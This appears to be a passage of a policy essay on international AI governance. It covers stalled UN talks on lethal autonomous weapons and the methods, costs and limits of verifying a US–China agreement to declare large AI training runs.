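Some American analysts instead recommend making the country's AI industry less exposed. Mazarr's plan includes hiding and dispersing parts of it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the industry more resilient. Wildeford and Delaney describe a riskier option, in which the United States hardens its projects, keeps rivals uncertain about its progress and threatens massive retaliation for sabotage. Concealment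 might make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would make a later limit on computing power much harder to verify.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want laboratories to be secure against well-financed terrorists, but not against the best efforts of a rival superpower, since each side has to be able to see and disrupt the other's work. This requirement is awkward because a foreign government might steal a company's most dangerous model and could then guard its copy badly.

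Threats may be more useful after states have agreed on a limit than before. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes that governments publicly agree to punish any state that breaks an AI agreement, with a penalty larger than what it gained from cheating. A state facing this threat would know which rule to keep and could expect to be left alone if it kept it.

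## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent longer trying to limit autonomous weapons than any other military use of AI. Since 2013 they have discussed these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The convention's restrictions are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon or hazard, such as mines or incendiary weapons. There are five protocols, and most members want a sixth on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the members failed to agree even to start negotiating it.

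### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The experts in the talks took about ten years to agree on a description of these weapons. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This would include a drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks the ones it finds, but not a missile that a pilot aims at a particular ship.

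On 4 September 2026, the last day of the experts' talks, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood the final wording. According to a United Nations transcript, a system counts as an autonomous weapon if it "is capable of" choosing and attacking targets, whatever its designers intended. The group considered definitions based on purpose or main function but did not adopt them. An exception covers attacks in which people have picked out a specific group of targets themselves, such as one particular formation. If people give the system only a category, and the system works out which objects belong to that category and which to attack, it is an autonomous weapon.

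Unlike the ban on biological weapons, which depends on purpose, a definition based on capability can be applied without judging intentions. But it covers many modern weapons, and no major army would give them all up. The agreed text therefore focuses on how armies use these weapons, and above all on human judgment and control.

### From expert meetings to a draft

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the members agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts, and that such meetings took place each year from 2014 to 2016. A review conference in 2016 replaced these meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member.

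In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. The principles gave states no obligations beyond those in existing law.

In 2023 the group received the more ambitious task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" within three years, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In den Bosch proposed a draft in 2024, and delegates spent two and a half years revising it. By September 2025, 42 states had said it was good enough to negotiate from, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

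The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, partly by cutting text that some members disliked. Several delegates complained at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had mentioned the weapons' reliability and predictability and the traceability of their use, and that the final report mentioned none of them. Austria's delegate objected that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, attributes the removal of several safeguards to American and Russian negotiators.

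The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so the balance of opinion is easier to see there. Its disarmament committee, which includes every UN member, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

| Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions, none of which is legally binding. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third, in which the UN General Assembly called on the convention's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations".

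Secretary-General António Guterres had asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. He leaves office at the end of the year without one.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He said that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that they might reduce the harm from attacks. He agreed that people should control them, but wanted each state to decide how. Russia also has a practical reason to resist limits. In Ukraine both sides jam each other's radio links, so a drone that can complete an attack after losing contact with its operator is valuable.

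The American delegate was warmer about the talks and praised the agreed definition. The delegate asked for several more years to clarify how existing law applies, with states voluntarily sharing how they comply with it. By November, according to the legal news service JURIST, the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. The United States would find a treaty harder to change than the Pentagon's own directive.

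The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists Israel with the United States and Russia among the big arms producers that oppose binding rules. Israeli diplomats have argued over the years that existing law is adequate and that more precise weapons could spare civilians.

China's position is less clear. In September its delegate supported developing rules within the convention, by consensus, and said little else. Since 2018 China has said it would accept a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly, as weapons that cannot be stopped once launched, among other criteria. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could sign such a ban and keep nearly everything it is developing.

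Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand led the effort for a binding protocol, according to JURIST. They argue that the laws of war assume a human decision and leave too much unresolved when a machine selects the target. Austria's delegate warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law for itself. The Philippine delegate said the matter should not be left mainly to the great military powers. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

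The deletion of the passage on predictability weakens the Russian and American case that existing law is sufficient. That law forbids indiscriminate attacks, and a commander can obey it only by knowing roughly what a weapon will do after launch. States that consider the law sufficient should have had little difficulty accepting a passage that states this requirement.

### One week in November

*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported that Russia blocked the agenda of the Seventh Review Conference on its opening day, 16 November. The dispute was about the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), Russia had demanded at two smaller meetings the week before that observers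 speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and that the whole segment stop if any member complained. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say, and the United States also objected. Both meetings ended without an agenda.

When the members did discuss autonomous weapons, they negotiated largely behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks how the wording changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgments are partisan, but the sequence of drafts is informative.

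| Time | What the expert group would be asked to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
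| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. A mandate to negotiate would have committed Russia to bargaining over the terms of an agreement, whereas delegates can "elaborate" a text for years and still maintain that they never agreed to a treaty.

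The conference ended just before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The members will wait until the group has a draft to decide, also by consensus, whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

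The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who spoke of a glass "half full or half empty". In the thirteenth year of talks, the group's task has become slightly stronger, since it must now write an instrument and not just elements of one.

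### What the consensus rule does

Suppose that each member i would accept a text of any strictness up to sᵢ. If a simple majority decided, the text could be as strict as the 65th most willing of the 128 members would accept. Under consensus it can be no stricter than

s = min(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₂₈)

so the least willing member sets the limit. Some of the 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted may not belong to the convention, but the supporters would probably still have won a two-thirds vote.

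The rule also affects bargaining, because a state that is content to see the talks fail can wait while the others keep making offers. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said on the last day that "we cannot leave the table with empty hands". Russia was under no such pressure, and the treaty's supporters made most of the concessions that night.

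Procedural decisions also require consensus, so a single member can hold up a meeting over something unrelated to weapons. Russia had already done this in March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, when it refused to let the expert group adopt an agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, whom Løvold quotes, argues that consensus in the convention has gradually changed from an aspiration into a requirement, which leaves it "vulnerable to strategic exploitation".

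The consensus rule has the advantage of keeping the major powers in the talks, because nobody can outvote them. The REAIM summits on military AI instead let each government choose whether to endorse a text, and by 2026 neither the United States nor China would endorse one.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

The same convention banned blinding lasers in October 1995 despite its consensus rule. The United States had been the most important opponent of a ban and was developing lasers that could damage eyes. In September 1995 the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the review conference adopted the protocol a few weeks later. No army had come to rely on such weapons by then. The protocol has no provision for checking compliance.

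The landmine talks at the same review conference went badly. Members met again in 1996 and agreed only to tighten the existing rules, which many governments thought far too weak for a weapon that killed and maimed thousands of civilians a year. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing country to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. The negotiators met in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when it didn't get them. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban, but Russia, China, India and Israel did not.

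The treaty achieved a good deal without them. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, legal trade in mines has almost disappeared, and the United States followed much of the ban for years without joining. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, felt threatened and left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

Autonomous weapons resemble mines more than lasers because armies already want them. AI-assisted weapons have appeared in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times. The convention last added restrictions on weapons in 1995 and 1996. Its only protocol since then, from 2003, covers clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

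### How could anyone check?

A drone's onboard computer might mark possible targets on a screen for an operator, who presses a button to approve each attack. An engineer could remove the approval step with a software update, and the drone would look the same. Inspectors who had read the code could not be sure the same code was still running a day later. Few states would let them read it anyway. In September, Turkey's delegate put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require anyone to share source code or training data. Wreckage from a strike may show that a drone was able to act alone, but not whether somebody approved the target.

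The definition based on capability helps only a little. It covers a drone that already has an autonomous mode, whether or not anyone uses it, but it is less clear whether it covers a drone that needs one more update to gain one.

Inspectors might do better to check records of what people did. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a record of every attack. The control station would save the video and the operator's commands, then calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The army would send only the hash to an international body and keep the file secret. If a rival later accused it of letting a machine choose the target, the army could show investigators the file, and they would recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had edited it. The army would have to reveal only the disputed files, so most of its secrets would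 be protected. The proposal would not help with an attack that the army never recorded, or with an operator who approved every target without looking.

Attacks can sometimes come too fast for a unit's operators to have approved each one. If a person needs t seconds to examine and approve a target, a force that makes n attacks in T seconds needs at least nt/T operators. A thousand attacks in one minute, at twenty seconds each, would take more than 330 people. If intelligence showed that the unit had only thirty operators, they could not have approved each strike as it happened. The attacker might answer that its planners had chosen the target formation in advance, which could put the attack outside the definition under the chair's reading.

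A treaty could also regulate features that are harder to change than software. Inspectors can see whether an armed drone has the radio receiver it needs to be called off, and tests can show how long it can fly. States could limit the flight time of weapons that search for their own targets, which would leave less time for conditions to change after launch. A receiver proves that a person could intervene, but not that anyone is monitoring the drone.

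The voluntary exchanges the American delegate suggested would be easier to arrange. The delegate described them as a confidence-building measure, in which states would tell each other how they test autonomous weapons and review their legality. Rivals would learn how an army intends to control its weapons, but not what the army does in combat.

### A treaty without the major powers

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now write them elsewhere. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway and others to prepare a parallel process modelled on the mine ban. A group of willing states could restore the predictability requirement, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and decide by vote.

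In September, Singapore's delegate raised the main objection, that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the countries most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them out of the convention, because rival forums might deepen the divisions.

The landmine ban worked without the major powers partly because mines had become less useful to modern armies. Autonomous weapons are becoming more useful, and the countries that left the mine ban because of Russia would have the same reason to stay out of a ban on them. If states keep their agreements mostly because they fear retaliation, as Lamberth and Scharre found, a treaty that Russia had not joined would offer Poland no protection. It would mainly restrain countries that face no powerful enemy, although it could still slow the spread of cheap autonomous weapons if enough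 of the countries that make the parts joined.

Major powers such as Russia and the United States can accept a weaker text because it asks for little beyond what they say the law already requires. Such a text could still give rivals a shared definition of autonomous weapons and a habit of exchanging information, and a stricter agreement might build on both. But the group will work on the text until the end of 2028, and by then armies may depend on autonomous weapons far more than any army depended on blinding lasers.

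The treaty's supporters probably lose little by pursuing both. They can still draft a stricter text of their own under the new mandate, and a finished draft with many signatures might put some pressure on the expert group. Neither text is likely to make Russia, the United States and China limit the weapons they most fear from each other. They would have to negotiate those limits with one another directly. The only hint of that so far is an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Washington says it reached with Beijing in Shenzhen but Beijing has not confirmed.

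## An agreement to declare large training runs: how it could be checked

Inspectors can at least count the chips in a data centre and measure its power use, whereas they can't tell from examining a drone whether its software waits for a person to approve each attack. Daley builds on this advantage with a deliberately demanding test case in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold and let the other side monitor it. An undeclared run above the threshold would be a violation, whatever the model was for, but a declared run could be as large as its developer liked.

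Daley calls this reciprocal warning. Both countries would keep developing AI, but neither could surprise the other with a very large new model. Each government would require its laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A jointly run technical secretariat would compare the records with a list of chips. If the secretariat found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access, a visit during which the host may shield equipment unrelated to the agreement. Other countries that host AI chips would also have to cooperate, since a developer could otherwise train abroad.

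### How long a large run takes

The time a training run needs is

t = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, s the top speed of each chip and u the utilisation, meaning the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Take a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order, and chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% utilisation. Then 100,000 chips reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, while 5,000 chips need about 579 days.

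*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which are roughly this fast, need about 10 megawatts of power. The table scales that figure up and down.

| Chips | Power | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 29 days |
| 5,000 | 5 MW | 579 days | 58 days |
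| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 289 days |

These times determine how fast the checks have to work. An inspector who visits a cluster of 100,000 chips every two months could miss an entire illegal run. Intelligence agencies would have a year and a half to find a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips before it finished a run. A lower threshold shortens both periods. Published proposals for forbidding large runs set the limit between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. At 10²⁴, the 5,000 chips would finish in less than six days.

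### The chip count and the declaration

Suppose an American company plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips. At the speeds above, the run will take 87 days and pass the threshold on day 29.

Long before that, both governments would have exchanged lists of their large clusters. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) think inspectors could start on this immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because the chips come from a narrow supply chain and several small sites can work together on one training run. Inspectors could follow random samples of new chips from the factory to the data centre and then to the scrapyard. Chips sold before the agreement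 would be harder to trace.

A chip's rough location could also be checked remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds comes from at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could send the replies from another machine.

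The company then tells the secretariat when the run will start, which cluster it will use and how many operations it will take. During training, it regularly saves a snapshot of the model. It keeps the snapshots and sends the secretariat only a hash of each one, which would expose any later change to the file.

Baker and colleagues break the problem of checking such a declaration into four claims, all of which must hold:

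- The company did the work it declared.
- That work meets the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
- No large group of chips is missing from the lists.

A violator will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake, so the chance of catching a violation roughly equals the lowest of the four detection rates. Excellent monitoring of known data centres does little good if a rival can hide another one. Under Daley's agreement, the second claim is fairly easy to check because the main rule concerns the size of the run. An agreement that required safety tests would also have to define what counts as passing.

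### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle check all four claims by itself.

| Layer | What it measures | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The code, data and models that a chip handles | Work on chips with flaws or hidden back doors | Needs years of development, and perhaps new chips |
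| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Encrypted data and links that taps cannot reach | No complete method of analysis |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running of samples | The total work done, and whether declared results are genuine | Jobs small enough to fall within the margin of error | Important technical problems unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Violations by a small, loyal group | Usable at short notice |
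| Interviews with staff | What employees reveal under questioning | Well-prepared lies | Usable at short notice |
| National intelligence | What spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal | Well-guarded projects | In use already |

**Security features in the chips** would give the clearest view. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could sign a certificate for each job recording which code and data produced which model. A related feature, confidential computing, would let the secretariat run an agreed test on the company's model without seeing the model itself. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing.

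The weakness is that the chips doing the work would also be used to certify it. Chinese inspectors would have to trust chips designed in California, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei's. They could take sample chips apart layer by layer and scan them for back doors, but only if the designers disclosed a good deal about how the chips should look. Such features also have a discouraging record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

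Ansari reviews several designs for tamper-resistant counters that would measure a chip's operations. One would spread 10,000 tiny security blocks across each chip and take up less than 1% of its area, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the companies began now, the controls would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034.

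**Network taps** copy some of the data that chips send each other, so that analysts can compare it with the declared job. The links inside a server would reveal the most, but they are proprietary and carry about a terabyte a second. Links between servers are easier to tap but show less. Even there, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the taps could keep only samples. Researchers can't yet reliably confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

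**Sensors** can record how much power the chips draw without reading any data. They would support compute accounting, Baker and colleagues' term for checking that the declared jobs explain nearly all the work the chips could have done. In the example, 100,000 chips provide 208 million chip-hours in 87 days, and at 40% utilisation the declared run uses them all. But if the company's engineers have secretly raised utilisation to 55%, they finish the declared run in 63 days and have 24 days left for a hidden run of about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold.

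Utilisation varies from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the hardware, and around 50% is common in training. The secretariat could be cautious and assume that every company is highly efficient, but it would then accuse honest companies whose software was slow. Power readings narrow the range but don't give an exact figure. For example, chips often repeat calculations to avoid fetching stored results, which uses power without doing any extra training. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using power, network traffic and similar signals. The operators in those tests weren't trying to evade detection, and nobody has systematically tested the software on operators who are.

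The people who work on AI models may be the best source of evidence about violations in the early years of an agreement. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people it would be 18%. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore use a small group and choose its members for loyalty. AI makes it easier to use a small group, because a laboratory that automates its engineering needs fewer engineers.

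To protect informants, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office guarded by the other side and stay for the same length of time. The employer then cannot tell who talked. This rule would need no new technology, but it is hard to imagine either government sending the staff of a military AI project to these meetings.

Baker and colleagues treat physical inspection as a supplement to the six layers because inspectors searching for a secret site first need to know where to look. Ansari nevertheless rates it among the few methods that could be deployed now, along with coarse power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records. Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. On-chip counters and proofs of how a company trained a model both still need research. Scher and Thiergart agree that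 most methods are years away. They rightly argue that governments could often make up for missing technology by granting more access, but access is what governments least want to give.

### Re-running part of the work

By day 40 the company has sent the secretariat hundreds of hashes. The secretariat picks two consecutive snapshots at random and asks the company to prove that its declared training leads from one to the other. The company brings the snapshots, the code and the data to a small, specially secured cluster. The secretariat's staff rerun that stretch of training and compare the result with the later snapshot.

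Neither side would let the other control this cluster. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the secretariat supplies and guards the computers in an inner room, while the company's side guards the outer room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave. The cluster can take in a great deal of information but releases only a short verdict.

How many samples would the secretariat need? If a fraction f of the records is false and it checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

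1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would expose false reporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence, however large the cluster. Far fewer checks might be enough to catch a violation of Daley's agreement. To hide a run of 10²⁶ operations behind a declared run three times as large, a company would have to disguise a quarter of the cluster's work. Eleven random checks would then find a false record with 96% confidence.

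This assumes that each check reliably recognises a false record, which is difficult. A cheat might join pieces of two different training runs and present them as one, so that only the joins, which are rare, would look wrong. It might also write code that seems to train the model but copies in numbers prepared beforehand. The secretariat can make such tricks harder by requiring random starting values and a random order of training data. It can also test whether a snapshot of the model shows traces of the data it was just trained on. Researchers have tried these defences only in limited experiments. A random order is also impossible when a model generates its own training material as it learns, as happens in some forms of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

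### When a sample does not match

If the re-run gives a different result from the company's snapshot, the cause may be harmless. Computers round off long decimals, and the final digits depend on the order in which chips add the numbers, so two runs can gradually diverge even when the company has been honest.

Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses. The secretariat would begin by asking for an explanation and could then investigate that part of the run more closely. If doubts remained, it could demand more intrusive checks at that site or a temporary halt of the cluster. Partial penalties would come last. Daley wants the two governments to decide in advance what counts as a serious breach, and suggests consequences such as tighter inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

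The parties would also need to know whether a company had cheated alone or with its government's help. Baker and colleagues suggest using the duty to report violations as a test. A government should notice a violation on its own territory before foreigners do, so if it says nothing, the other side can reasonably suspect it was involved.

The dispute has to be settled before the training ends. In the example, the secretariat finds the mismatch on day 40, 47 days before the company finishes the model. If two rounds of letters and a visit take three months, the model will already exist, and somebody may have copied it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during the run and a quick procedure for challenges.

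### A gateway that neither side has to trust

The company will suspect the secretariat of spying through any equipment it supplies, and the secretariat will suspect that the company's own equipment reports false data. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that does not need a processor that both sides trust. It sits where the data centre's cables connect to the outside and records everything that goes in or out. It cannot stop a secret training run inside, but it should make it very hard to get the results out unnoticed.

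1. Each side's device picks a random number and locks in its choice before seeing the other's. The gateway combines the two, so the result is random as long as one side was honest.
2. Every packet of data has a few fields that the sender can fill freely and could use to hide a message. The gateway overwrites them, using the shared random numbers where predictable values would weaken security.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a code either.
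4. A processor calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the secretariat. The company has to keep the contents.
5. Later the secretariat picks some of the hashes. The company sends the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced them.

The two sides watch each other's processors through optical splitters, simple parts without electronics that divide a beam of light in two. The company receives a copy of everything that goes to the secretariat and can confirm that it contains only hashes. The secretariat can use the same method to confirm that the gateway used the agreed random numbers.

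The largest remaining leak is in the answers that AI models give to users. A model often chooses at random among several likely words, and because of rounding differences a re-run cannot reproduce every choice exactly. A cheat could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token, which is a word or part of a word. If 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak comes to

0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits a second

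At that rate, a cheat could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes the worst case, in which every chip is busy and the cheat controls every answer. Software that makes the calculations exactly repeatable would reduce the leak. The Chinese company DeepSeek published such software with its V4 model in April 2026.

Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. So far they have only simulated the device in software, at about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,500 times as much, although other groups have built hardware that rewrites packets at that speed.

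The design also assumes that data can leave only through the cables, so someone has to make sure that nobody carries out a disk or sends signals over the power line. A laboratory that used a secret model only inside the building would have little to export. If the model were doing AI research, a few lines describing its best idea might be valuable enough on their own, and a gateway is unlikely to block every short message. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore combine the gateway with checks on the chips.

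### Chips that nobody declared

Everything so far applies to known data centres. To find the others, intelligence agencies can follow the chips or look for the buildings.

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Based on this count, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A single cheat could have hidden at most that many, and probably fewer, because the chips probably belong to many small owners.

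A data centre can be recognised from outside mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips needs large chillers or cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because there are many more of them to check. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

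Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that agencies could find most sites with at least 10,000 chips if nobody tried to conceal them. Agencies could not rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a government did try to conceal it, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their evidence comes from public research, so intelligence agencies may do better than this estimate.

At a threshold of 10²⁶, this is uncomfortable but perhaps tolerable. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would have to run for more than nine months and would need power, spare parts and staff who kept quiet throughout. A cheat could also divide the chips between two sites of 5,000, each too small to stand out in satellite images, and link them over the internet. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Start-ups have already used computers spread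 across continents to train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It isn't clear whether such methods can keep up with the largest projects.

Finding hidden sites should become easier in one respect once an agreement is in force. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the only chips left to find are those hidden at the start, and these will age. Production is concentrated enough for such tracking because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last. China is spending heavily on its own chip industry, and the controls that take longest to develop might not be ready until after the factories have spread.

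### How a threshold loses its meaning

A run of 10²⁶ operations matters because of what the resulting model can do, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the operations needed halved every nine months, as they once did for image recognition, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ run after 27 months with an eighth of the operations. The 5,000 hidden chips would then need 72 days for the run instead of 579.

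The governments could lower the threshold to keep up, but more companies would then have to report, and a violation could take place in a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the search for hidden sites would fail before the other checks did. Hidden sites become harder to find as they shrink, while monitoring known chips and tracking new ones work much the same at any threshold.

Developers can also produce more capable models without a large new run. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it originally. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Ansari describes a loophole in which a company trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. Daley's agreement would partly close this loophole, because the company would have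 to declare the teacher's run even if it never released the model. The agreement would not stop a company from distilling another company's model. Developers might also split one long run into many short ones, so the rule should add up all the training behind a model.

Heavier computing when a model is used is harder to cover. Suppose a model trained with half the threshold amount of computing solves a difficult problem 5% of the time. If its developer lets it try 100 times, the tries are independent and there is a way to recognise a correct answer, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. None of that work counts as training. The agreement could count it, but the secretariat would then have to monitor the everyday services of every large AI company.

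Scher and Thiergart suggest physically separating training from use. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let chips connect quickly within groups of, say, 128, but only slowly to anything outside the group. Such groups could serve users but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. The limit would work less well as developers learn to train over slow connections, and it would not restrict models that think for longer on their own chips.

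Some proposals would also monitor researchers or restrict work on algorithms. Daley accepts that the threshold is a temporary indicator and that the two governments would have to revise what they monitor as the technology changed. Baker and colleagues also doubt that limits on computing could hold back any particular ability for ever. They think the purpose of verification is to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others have the same abilities. If they are right, a threshold that covers only the largest runs is still useful, as long as those runs continue to produce the most dangerous models.

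### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Even routine reports can reveal secrets. A list of when each cluster was busy shows how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of broken chips show how reliable a country's computing supply is. A foreign agency could combine these records with satellite images, job advertisements and customs data, and analyse them again years later with better AI.

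Daley argues that this produces a feedback loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The other government then has less evidence and more doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement in that country use those doubts to demand a higher standard of proof, much as Americans did when they argued over three inspections or seven. Meeting that standard requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. AI speeds up the loop because a program that can find an illegal training run in a mass of records can also find everything else in them.

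In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis means that a rival needs less access to be reassured, but also that a host can safely give less. A deal becomes easier to reach only if the access the rival needs falls faster than the access the host can safely give. Improving the sensors alone may therefore not help, or may even make a deal harder to reach.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A filterable system would separate the answer to the compliance question from all other information before anything reached the inspectors. Inspectors usually promise to ignore information irrelevant to the agreement. The inspected side could also verify what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would have to state which attackers they were guarding against and test how much leaked when someone asked many questions or combined the answers with other data.

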